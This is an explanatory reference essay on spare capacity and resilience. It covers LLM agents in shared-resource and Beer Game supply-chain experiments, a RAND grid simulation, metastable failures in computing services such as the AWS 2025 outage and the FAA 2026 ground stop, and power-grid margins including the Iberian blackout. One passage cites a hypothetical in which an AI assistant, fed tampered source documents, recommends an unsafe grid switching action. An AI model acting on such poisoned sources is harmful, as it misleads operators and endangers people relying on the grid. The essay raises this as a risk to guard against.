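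*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also found that language models overloaded a shared resource more often than coin flips would. With four agents and room for two, fair coins cause overload in 31% of rounds, compared with 72.5% for the large models and 53.8% for the small ones, though model size wasn't the only difference between those runs. Agents don't have to be similar to cause overload. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that each ask for a reasonable amount can together exceed a shared limit, even though a workable division exists.

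### Do AI agents make supply chains steadier?

The agents above all chose at the same moment, whereas each firm in a supply chain reacts to orders from the firm it supplies. Small changes in customer demand can then become large swings at the factory. This *bullwhip effect* means that suppliers further up the chain need more slack. The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, reproduces it with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders stock from the next, deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

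In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put a language model in each of the four roles and played the game 30 times with the same demand. The cost covers unsold stock and late orders.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation, as % of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
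| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

More than 100 students had played the same game in teams. Without any help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and Qwen had costs 77% lower.

Games that should have been identical differed widely, which the averages do not show. The retailer's orders hardly varied from one game to the next, but the factory's varied a great deal, and the spread grew from week to week. The spread remained when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents were creating shocks of their own. A firm that sizes its buffer from customer demand alone would not allow for these shocks.

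Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order didn't help. Long and colleagues think this is because the models shared systematic faults, such as overreacting to a shortage and forgetting goods already on the way, so extra answers repeated the same errors. A spending limit on each agent worked better, lowering costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, because an agent that ran short could no longer place a huge panic order.

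Training on simulated supply chains helped most. The team trained one model on the results of all four roles, then ran a separate copy in each role. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the models didn't coordinate as well. This seems to be the seal maker's problem again, because each model's training leaves out the costs it causes for the other roles.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the game with four line-ups of DeepSeek and GPT models and compared the swings in orders with those of human players. Orders became more variable further up the chain in every line-up. The average variance of orders was between 29 and 58 for the models, against 1,148 and 8,434 in two human studies. A few players whose orders swung wildly accounted for most of the human average, and the medians were much closer, at 12 to 23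 for the models and 20 and 31 for people. The models mainly avoided the extreme cases, and their typical game was only somewhat steadier than a human one. Letting the agents see one another's stocks lowered the median variance in all four line-ups.

People may also be the wrong standard for judging AI, since a firm can let a formula place its orders. Jiang and colleagues tested a simple rule that orders according to recent demand and found no significant amplification of swings in demand. Two conventional learning programs, each rewarded for the profit at its own stage of the supply chain, did amplify them. A language model may well make a supply chain steadier if it replaces a panicky manager, but it could make the chain less steady if it replaces a sound formula.

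### RAND's grid game

Agents can also affect a system by making moves that others can't correct. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explores this by adapting an existing model of an electricity grid. The players are generators, which pay to produce power, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers and earn money from what those consumers use. All players pay a heavy penalty if total generation and consumption don't match.

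At each step, the model picks one player at random to change how much it generates or consumes, unless a network fault has cut that player off. The player usually chooses the option that pays best given what everyone else is doing, but occasionally a worse one. The team tested four AI capabilities one at a time, giving each to between one and about a dozen players of each type. They ran each set-up 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

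| AI capability | How the model represents it | Result for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | AI players consider every option, others only those near their current one | Good with a few AI players, often unstable with many |
| Faster decisions | AI players get more turns | Settled at a stable level |
| Better connection | AI players are half as likely to be cut off | Settled at a stable level |
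| Better selection | AI players choose the best option more often | Settled at a stable level |

With a few wide-choice players, the grid reached its best result quickly and mostly stayed there. Adding more got it there even faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse equilibrium, which no player could improve by changing only its own plan. In the team's copy of the original model, where every player considers every option, no run that reached this equilibrium recovered.

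Occasional bad choices were the cause. Suppose a player is 100,000 times less likely to pick any particular bad option than the best one. With 10 bad options, it makes a mistake about once in 10,000 turns, but with 1,000, about once in 100. A player with more options can also make much bigger mistakes, because its options include drastic changes. The next player often can't make up for these, because it is the wrong type or its own limits are too tight. Players without AI moved only a little at a time, so others could easily correct their errors. They acted as a buffer, and the grid did well as long as they were in the majority.

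This result comes from one algorithm in one model, as Tapia and colleagues stress. They couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results, and their version leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. It also represents AI as considering more options without getting better at choosing among them. A real system that could weigh more options would probably also make fewer bad choices, but the main runs didn't combine the two.

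Small, cautious changes protected the grid, and they don't have to come from people. When the team also restricted the AI players to small changes, the grid settled at a stable level, though a lower one than with a few unrestricted AI players. An operator could impose such a limit on any controller.

Other RAND work found that AI can add to the grid's margin. Researchers modelled a very cold week in Europe, when heating pushed the grid close to its limits. According to RAND's account of the study, AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moves electricity use to cheaper times of day hardly affected prices, but it increased reserves and smoothed sharp changes in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

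When a grid has little spare capacity, a small cut in demand can double its reserves. If it is using 95% of its capacity, cutting demand by about 5% doubles what is left. Another RAND report, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), found that combining AI applications wouldn't necessarily improve energy security across the board. The demand savings also exclude the electricity that AI itself uses.

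The two results are compatible. Software that lowers demand in many buildings adds slack, and large, uncorrected moves like those in the grid game can use it up. The cold-week study is closer to existing products, but it is also a model.

### Less time to step in

Grid operators already use AI to find and isolate faults faster than a person could. Speed helps because a fault does more damage the longer it lasts. But Thapa and colleagues worry that software could also make harmful decisions too fast for anyone to intervene.

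The effect of speed depends on whether each action makes an error larger or smaller. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and take over. If software acts every ten minutes and each action makes the error 10% larger, the error has grown by a third when the person takes over. If it acts every minute, the error is 17 times its original size. But if each action makes the error 10% smaller, the faster software has removed 96% of it by then, and the slower software only 27%.

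In RAND's grid game, faster decisions alone did no harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because the game has no human supervisor who could be too late, and "faster" only means that some players get more turns than others. The Beer Game gives more reason for concern, because the differences between identical games grew with each round of orders. Agents that ordered daily instead of weekly might produce equally large differences much sooner, although shorter delivery times would work against this.

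An automatic limit doesn't depend on how quickly people react. The spending caps in the Beer Game stopped panic orders before they went out. Google introduces new versions of Autopilot one data centre at a time, several hours apart, so that engineers can spot a fault and reverse the change before it reaches the rest. This delays the update by a few hours, but Autopilot otherwise runs by itself.

### Staff and manual fallbacks

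People who could take over when software fails are a form of slack too, and automation makes them look idle. Suppose 20 controllers each make 15 decisions an hour, or 300 together. Software takes over 90% of the decisions, and the company keeps four controllers for the remaining 30 an hour. They can handle 60, so they are busy only half the time, which looks like a comfortable margin. If the software fails, the four controllers receive all 300 decisions an hour, and 240 have to wait. A two-hour failure leaves 480 decisions waiting, which is eight hours' work for the four controllers.

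Southwest Airlines had a similar problem in 2022, when its schedulers had to take over the work of its crew software and there were too few of them to do it in time. The software was old and not AI, but the shortage would have been the same if it had been AI.

The staff who remain may also be less able to judge what the software proposes. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action on a grid because someone has tampered with its source documents. An operator who is tired, short of time and used to good advice may accept the recommendation. Thapa and colleagues also list thin staffing and unclear responsibility between operators and suppliers as reasons recovery could be slow. These risks are plausible, but the evidence for them is a synthesis of other literature, not a count of incidents.

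Long and colleagues instead expect managers who no longer place routine orders to have more time for major disruptions. This could be true at a company that keeps its managers, but is less likely at one that justifies the software by the salaries it saves. Even managers who stay may lose practice at placing orders themselves.

A company can keep some of this slack without keeping all 20 controllers. It can plan a reduced service that four people could manage if the software failed, and decide in advance which four-fifths of its decisions to drop. Dutch railways prepared a reduced timetable of this kind after the snow of 2012.

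## How do computing services fail when spare capacity runs out?

After a short shock, a computing service may get stuck in an overload that keeps itself going long after the cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and described it with examples from years of running large services.

### A database and its retries

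One of their examples is a database close to its limit whose clients retry failed queries. Suppose the database can answer 300 queries a second and a website normally sends it 280. If the website gets no answer within one second, it retries the query once.

A network switch now fails for ten seconds. The website keeps sending queries, almost all of them twice. If the network delivers them all when the switch recovers, more than 5,000 queries reach the database at once, which is about 18 seconds' work. New queries join the back of the queue and wait far longer than a second, so the website sends each of them twice too. The database now receives 560 queries a second and can answer 300. It runs at full capacity, but nearly every answer arrives after the website has stopped waiting. The queue keeps growing by 260 queries every second, even though the switch is working again.

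Turning away a tenth of the users doesn't help, because retries double the remaining 252 queries a second to 504. The load before retries has to fall below 150 queries a second, which means turning away almost half the users. The operator could switch off retries instead, but if that takes a minute, about 21,000 queries will already be waiting. With only 20 queries a second of spare capacity, the database needs about 17 minutes to clear them, and nearly every answer is late until then. Engineers often restart servers in such a failure because a restart discards the queue.

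### The load from which a service recovers

The database has three possible states. Below 150 queries a second it is *stable*, since even doubled load fits within its capacity. Between 150 and 300 it is *vulnerable* and works well until a large enough shock puts it in the *failed* state. Operators knowingly run services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. This website would need 87% more databases to keep each one below 150 queries a second, and the extra ones would make no visible difference on an ordinary day.

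Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the boundary:

stable load = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest shrinkage of capacity).

In this example, one retry can double the load and capacity does not shrink, so the stable load is 300 / 2 = 150 queries a second. The resilience margin is the stable load minus the normal load. A utilisation chart instead shows the distance to peak capacity, which is 20 queries a second in every row below when the load is 280.

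| Retry rule | Stable load | Margin at a load of 280 | Margin at a load of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 300 | 20 | 180 |
| One retry per query | 150 | −130 | 30 |
| Three retries per query | 75 | −205 | −45 |
| Retries capped at 10% of normal queries | 273 | −7 | 153 |

A service with a negative margin might not recover unaided from a bad shock, but many shocks are mild. If the switch fails for half a second, 140 queries pile up, none of them waits a full second, and the queue clears in about seven seconds. Huang and colleagues therefore treat vulnerability as a matter of degree. They proved that a service recovers if the extra work that builds up during the shock stays below the limit set by the ratio of capacity to load. That limit is 7% more work at 280 queries a second and 50% more at 200.

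Capacity can shrink too. Suppose a *cache*, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of a website's requests. A database that can answer 300 queries a second can then support a site with 3,000 requests a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out, so no answers go back into the cache. Even at 2,800 requests a second, a drop in the cache's share from 90% to 89% overloads the database by raising its load from 280 queries a second to 308.

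A load test on a busy day started a feedback loop in a Twitter service. Longer queues filled the service's memory, so its software spent more time clearing memory, which slowed jobs and made the queues longer still. Engineers had to turn away traffic several times before the success rate stopped falling, and the rate stayed below target until the service restarted.

### Metastable failures in public incident reports

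Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fitted the pattern, besides the one at Twitter. They included at least 4 of the 15 major outages in the preceding decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. About 45% began with engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% with a surge in load. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, engineers had to shed load, meaning they refused or slowed some requests.

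Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, and the survey team had to use its judgement where a report gave few details. So the survey can show that metastable failures account for many bad outages, but not how often vulnerable services fail. It also describes a contrasting case, in which a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of capacity recovered by itself after a severe shock.

Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the first paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research knew about the problem before it had a name. Its remarks on organisations also reminded him of Rasmussen's work.

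### Why the queue stays full

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) models the retry loop with simple arithmetic. The server answers three requests per round. If more than four are waiting, callers send copies of the surplus, up to three per round. Starting from an empty queue, a surge of eight requests clears in five rounds, and one of nine clears in six. A surge of ten never clears, because the queue settles at seven and three new copies arrive each round as the server answers three requests, even if customers send no more requests. The paper also proves that a system in its model can get stuck only if it contains a feedback loop. Many loops are harmless, including an ordinary queue.

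A server running at half its capacity can also get stuck in overload. AWS researchers simulated one in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025). It could answer 10 requests a second and normally received 5, which looks comfortable by the queue formula at the start of this reference. Callers gave up after five seconds and could retry five times. The team tripled the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server was still stuck half an hour later when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

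The long queue is the wrong kind of slack. A request behind 150 others waits about 15 seconds, but its caller gives up after about 5, so the server spends all its time on requests that nobody wants any more. A request behind 35 others waits about 3.5 seconds and is still useful when its turn comes. The server rejects requests that don't fit in the shorter queue, which is bad for those callers but lets it serve the others.

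*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a related model of a server with the same speed, a load of 9.5 requests a second, a nine-second timeout and three retries. Ten minutes after a 200-second surge, the queue was still full. When arrivals were slowed to 8 a second, it emptied quickly. The formula above guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second, because three retries can quadruple the load. That is a safe lower bound, and the real threshold can be much higher.

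Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, found a similar gap between worst case and simulation. They modelled five services in a chain, each half busy, and made three of them fail 60% of requests. Retries could in theory have multiplied the load tenfold, but they raised it by only about a third because full queues dropped the excess. Even so, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 55.4% with no retries to 41.5% with the standard three. When retries were cut back as failures rose, 54.9% succeeded. The failures in the simulation didn't go away, so the results show retries making a fault worse while it lasts, but not whether the system would stay stuck afterwards.

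Their survey covered only popular Python projects. Of 113 retry settings, 35 retried with no delay. Only one randomised the delay, which stops thousands of callers from retrying at the same instant.

Operators usually respond by shedding load, but that may not address the cause. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to parts that each behave sensibly alone but together keep the failure going. For example, the caller retries to get an answer while the server works through its queue in order. In their model, either of two changes removed the failure without adding capacity: callers could wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server could answer new requests before repeated ones. They prefer the second because it doesn't add delay. It probably works best where one company controls both ends, because a third party's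 retries are hard to label in practice. They also report a failure at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, which an overload alarm might miss.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 combined an ordinary bug with an overload. AWS's report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, makes it possible to separate the two fairly clearly.

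The bug was in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. One program regularly writes a new plan listing which servers belong to each address. Three copies of another program apply the plans, so work continues if one copy fails. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the main address, a faster copy had applied a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its older one. The faster copy then deleted old plans in its routine clean-up, including the one now in use.

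At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the address was left with no servers behind it. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to restore the records by hand, finishing at 2:25 a.m. More servers would not have prevented the failure. The spare copies meant to make the system resilient helped cause it, because the fault could occur only when two of them interfered with each other.

The overload began after DynamoDB's address was repaired. A separate system manages the physical machines on which customers rent virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage, the leases gradually expired, and AWS couldn't start new virtual servers on machines without one. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to set up leases across the whole fleet. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the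 queue. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse".

AWS doesn't publish the figures, but invented ones can illustrate the margin. Suppose a manager looks after 10,000 machines, can set up 20 leases a second, and abandons any attempt not completed within five minutes. It can then rebuild up to 6,000 leases at once. If 1,000 leases expire together, rebuilding them takes 50 seconds. If all 10,000 expire, the last 4,000 attempts time out and have to be retried, which adds to the manager's work. The manager looks almost idle on an ordinary day, when only a few machines need a new lease, but the margin that matters is its capacity to rebuild every lease at once.

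The engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several things, they began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart the managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, about three hours after the database had recovered, so the overload lasted longer than the bug that set it off.

The delay had also created a backlog of network settings for new servers, which took until 10:36 to clear. Meanwhile, an automatic health check tested new servers before their settings had arrived, marked them as faulty, and took working equipment out of service, then put it back at the next check. This switching added load that slowed the health checker, so it removed still more equipment. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36. The failure looks like another case of two reasonable mechanisms interacting badly, but it may not have been metastable, because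 the late settings were still triggering it.

The main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, about 12 of them after engineers had restored the addresses. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so customers who kept spares running could use them, but customers who planned to start more servers when needed could not. AWS had the same problem with its Lambda service, which runs short programs on demand. Lambda lost servers to the faulty health checks and couldn't replace them until late morning.

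AWS doesn't use the word metastable in its report, but the lease manager fits the definition because the queue kept failing after the trigger had gone. Five months earlier, Isaacs and colleagues had written that they were already looking for such tipping points in AWS's management services. AWS doesn't say in the report whether the lease manager was among them. It has since promised to test this recovery routinely, to limit new work based on the queue's length, and to cap how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail.

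### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for four to five hours. According to the FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency's telecommunications network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable. Radio and radar links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic.

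The trouble began during routine work at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router as part of a move from copper lines to fibre. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports the account that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician failed to install the router on 21 October. On the second attempt, a fault in the main fibre line interfered with the set-up. The technician went ahead, and the resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network.

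This account is preliminary, and the parties disagree about the cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages kept circulating. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

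The evidence so far suggests that this flood had a continuing source, whereas the database stayed stuck even after the switch was repaired. The network steadied when L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed about three weeks earlier had also behaved abnormally. The two cases aren't entirely different, because circulating messages are a kind of loop, and nobody knows whether the flood would have died down if engineers had blocked only El Dorado.

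The old network must have had little room for unexpected traffic, because the flood amounted to only 200 to 250 attempts a second, which is modest for current equipment. Its backups weren't separate enough to help, as trouble affected both primary and backup lines at times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The FAA had also scheduled this kind of work in the daytime, when a failure grounds the most flights, and is now reconsidering that. The ground stop was a form of load shedding. Holding new flights on the ground let controllers use the radio and radar that still worked to land about 3,500 aircraft safely.

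The FAA had recently begun to introduce SMART, an AI tool for planning air traffic, and some people suspected it was involved. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any link that day (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*). The company has an obvious interest in denying it, but officials haven't blamed the tool either. Their explanations all concern the router, the contractor's work and the FAA's oversight of that work.

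### Signals of a thin margin

These cases suggest four measurements that utilisation charts leave out.

| Signal | What to compare | Thin margin in the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| Retry share | Load if every caller used all its retries, against capacity | 560 queries a second against 300 |
| Queue age | Waiting time in a full queue, against the callers' timeout | 15 seconds against 5 |
| Cache dependence | Load on the database with an empty cache, against its capacity | 2,800 requests a second against 300 |
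| Recovery time | Time to clear the backlog after a brief pause, against the pause | 7 seconds after half a second |

The share of traffic that consists of retries is easy to record, but on its own it gives a late warning. In the database example, it stays near zero on good days and reaches a half only when the service is already stuck. It can help engineers tell a surge of real customers from a self-sustaining overload, which needs a much deeper cut in load. For an early warning, engineers can calculate the stable load from the retry limit, the normal load and the capacity. This calculation is harder when requests pass through several services that each add their own retries, and Mehan and Saluja found no project that coordinated retries between services.

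The number of waiting requests means little without the speed of the server. A more useful measure is queue age, which is how long the request now being served has waited, compared with its caller's timeout. Once the queue age exceeds the timeout, the server's work is wasted because the caller has stopped waiting. The two AWS models suggest that trouble starts earlier. Isaacs and colleagues' server began to tip at about 40 waiting requests, when 50 would take the full timeout to serve, and Alvaro and colleagues' server began to tip at 65 to 75 out of 90. That puts the danger point at roughly 70% to 85% of the timeout. The models come from the same team and share many assumptions, so I would treat this range as a first guess for other services.

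Cache dependence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a good cache makes the database behind it look idle. Software that sizes capacity from recent use, like the systems in the previous section, might even reduce the database's capacity. A higher hit rate also makes the database's load more sensitive to a drop in that rate. If a cache handles 99% of requests, a fall to 98% doubles the load on the database, while a fall from 90% to 89% adds a tenth.

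Recovery time can be measured only after a disturbance, but small ones, such as a brief network fault or a restart, happen all the time. If no requests time out, the backlog from a pause clears in pause × load / (capacity − load). After a half-second pause, the database needs one second to catch up at a load of 200, seven seconds at 280 and more than fourteen at 290. An operator who saw recovery times rise from one second to seven would know spare capacity was shrinking, even without measuring capacity.

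But recovery time from small shocks is a poor guide to where the service will get stuck. In the small model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, surges of eight and nine requests cleared in five and six rounds, but a surge of ten never cleared. Alvaro and colleagues did find that recovery time climbs steeply near the dangerous region, but they calculated it for a server that starts with a full queue, a condition that operators rarely see and would not want to create on a live service.

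None of the four would have given much notice of the other two failures. AWS would have needed a more specific check on its lease manager, comparing the time needed to rebuild every lease with the time before an attempt expires. At the FAA, the best warning was the failed installation three weeks earlier. A limit on connection attempts from any one site might have contained the flood even if nobody had predicted it.

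## How do power grids measure their margin, and what now strains it?

The cloud companies in the last section mostly learned how thin their margins were when something failed. Grid operators have to calculate theirs in advance, because supply must match demand from second to second and a mismatch can black out a region. They track several margins, and a grid can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

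### Enough power plants

The *planning reserve margin* is the generating capacity expected at the yearly or seasonal peak minus the peak demand, divided by that demand. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, received offers of 134.7 gigawatts (GW) for winter 2026–27 against an expected peak of 113.4 GW, according to T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027*. The surplus of 21.3 GW gives a margin of 19%. Planners often choose a target margin that should keep shortages to about one day in ten years.

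The percentage doesn't show whether plants are likely to fail together. Suppose MISO's capacity consisted of 135 plants of 1 GW, each with a 5% chance of being out of order at peak demand. A shortage would take 22 failures at once, which has about a one-in-a-million chance if breakdowns are independent. If a cold spell freezes equipment and fuel supplies and raises each plant's chance of failure to 15%, the chance of a shortage is more than one in three. US grids got through the storms of early 2026 without major disruption, but Jim Robb, head of the reliability body NERC, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge" (T&D World, *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026*, 2026).

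The margin also depends on how planners calculate it. Britain's grid operator put its margin for winter 2026–27 at 9.5% of peak demand. In *Grid Margin of Error*, an opinionated energy newsletter, ENB Research Desk (2026) points out that the operator's previous method of counting wind power would have given 8.4%. Kathryn Porter, a critic of the operator, gets 0.8% by assuming less wind and half the imports. She calls this a stress scenario, not a forecast, but it shows how much the margin depends on assumptions about the weather and imports from neighbouring countries.

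*Operating reserves* are the capacity that operators can call on within seconds or minutes. Operators normally hold at least enough to replace the largest plant that could fail. In June 2026 NERC reported that these reserves were shrinking because more coal and gas plants were breaking down. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that unavailable energy rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 for gas, equivalent to another 6.7 GW of plants being broken all year. A reserve can also be in the wrong place, for example behind a power line that is already full.

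### The loss of any one part

Grid operators must also run the system so that it would survive the sudden loss of any single large element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Engineers call this rule *N-1*. If two equal lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), they may carry only 1,000 MW between them, because either must be able to take the whole flow alone. Five such lines may carry 4,000 MW, so a denser network can run at a higher utilisation.

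N-1 protects against one loss at a time, and after the first loss the grid may have no margin until operators have rearranged it. Albustami and Taha (2025) note in *The Iberian Blackout* that the standard computer check calculates flows and voltages on the main grid after they have settled. It therefore misses the first seconds after a loss and the voltages inside power plants, where protective switches may disconnect the plant. It also counts pieces of equipment lost, so it can treat a line fault as one loss even if the fault makes thousands of other machines switch off.

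### Frequency, voltage and swings

When a plant fails, the frequency of the whole grid starts to fall. The heavy spinning parts of the remaining power stations slow the fall by giving up some of their energy, an effect called *inertia*. The initial speed of the fall is

frequency × lost power / (2 × stored energy).

If a 50 Hz grid stores 100 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy and loses 1 GW of generation, its frequency starts to fall by 0.25 Hz per second. If the grid must cut off customers when the frequency has fallen by 1 Hz, reserves have about four seconds to respond. With half the inertia, they have about two. Inertia slows the fall in frequency, but knowing a grid's inertia doesn't show whether its voltage is safe, because voltage can become unsafe in one area while the frequency is normal.

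Voltage depends on *reactive power*, the part of the flow in alternating-current grids that does no useful work but is constantly produced and absorbed by equipment. A surplus raises the local voltage and a shortage lowers it. A power line produces a roughly constant amount and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If a fully loaded line produces 100 units and absorbs 100, at half load it still produces 100 but absorbs only 25, and the surplus of 75 raises the voltage. So a lightly used line has a wide margin against overheating but can narrow the grid's margin against high voltage.

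The *voltage margin* is how far the present voltage is from the level at which equipment disconnects to protect itself. Operators mostly see voltages on the main grid, but the protective switches often respond to the voltage behind a plant's transformer. In Albustami and Taha's computer models, the main-grid voltage alone was not enough to judge 98% of the plants.

Finally, distant groups of generators can swing against each other like weights joined by a spring. The *damping ratio* measures how quickly these swings fade. At 5%, a common minimum, a swing that repeats every five seconds halves in size in about 11 seconds. At 1%, it takes about 55 seconds. Operators can estimate the ratio with *phasor measurement units*, sensors that record voltage and current many times a second and share a common clock. The estimate can mislead if a faulty plant keeps driving the swing, because the swing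 then doesn't fade however well damped the grid is.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. The panel's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describe the collapse as Europe's first blackout from excessive voltage.

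Spain had enough generating capacity, since it was exporting about 5 GW. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, judged inertia "more than adequate" in his lecture *Iberian blackout* (2026). The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

The thin margin was in voltage, and Spanish rules were part of the reason. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while power plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At the top of the permitted range, the margin was therefore between zero and 5 kV. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's list of further weaknesses:

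- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.
- Several large conventional power stations gave the required voltage support less than 75% of the time.
- Operators switched *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand.
- Some plants had set their protection to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

Only ten conventional plants were adjusting voltage automatically, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was. One of two generators chosen to support the south-west had become unavailable the night before, and the operator did not replace it.

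Two oscillations preceded the collapse. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, came from the malfunctioning controls of a solar plant, according to Bialek. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia swung against eastern Europe. Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting lines and cutting exports. With less power spread over more lines, the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. The collapse took less than 90 seconds.

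| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and so absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on high voltage, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
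| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. The automatic defences then cut off customers to stop the frequency falling. They worked as designed, but Bialek explains that shedding that demand further reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage again.

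Spain had some of the slack it needed, but only about 58% of the shunt reactor capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise. Nobody could connect the rest by hand in time, and the panel has recommended automatic switching.

### Did any instrument show it?

Voltage on the main grid, the obvious gauge, looked acceptable. When the Granada transformer disconnected, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The oscillations broke none of the official incident scale's criteria, according to an extract from the panel's report that a blog reprinted as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The high voltage did not count either, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale includes only episodes longer than 30 seconds.

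*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, estimates damping at 1% or less during four episodes that day, the first at about 11:02. But the panel concluded that a plant was driving the 12:03 oscillation, so the estimate for that episode may be a poor measure of the grid's own damping. Low damping also indicated a risk of a different failure from the one that occurred, and the steps operators took to counter it used up voltage margin.

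A better clue was how far the voltage moved when nothing had broken. On 22 April it rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes in the south-west and passed 435 kV, and some customers' equipment disconnected. Two days later it fell by a similar amount just as fast. On the morning of the blackout it changed by about 45 kV in five minutes. EPRI notes that Spain's published rules set no limits on rapid voltage changes. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and the panel had criticised conventional plants, so the review's emphasis on the grid operator deserves some caution. But the official reports also record the voltage swings, and the panel now wants operators to adopt indicators of rapid voltage change.

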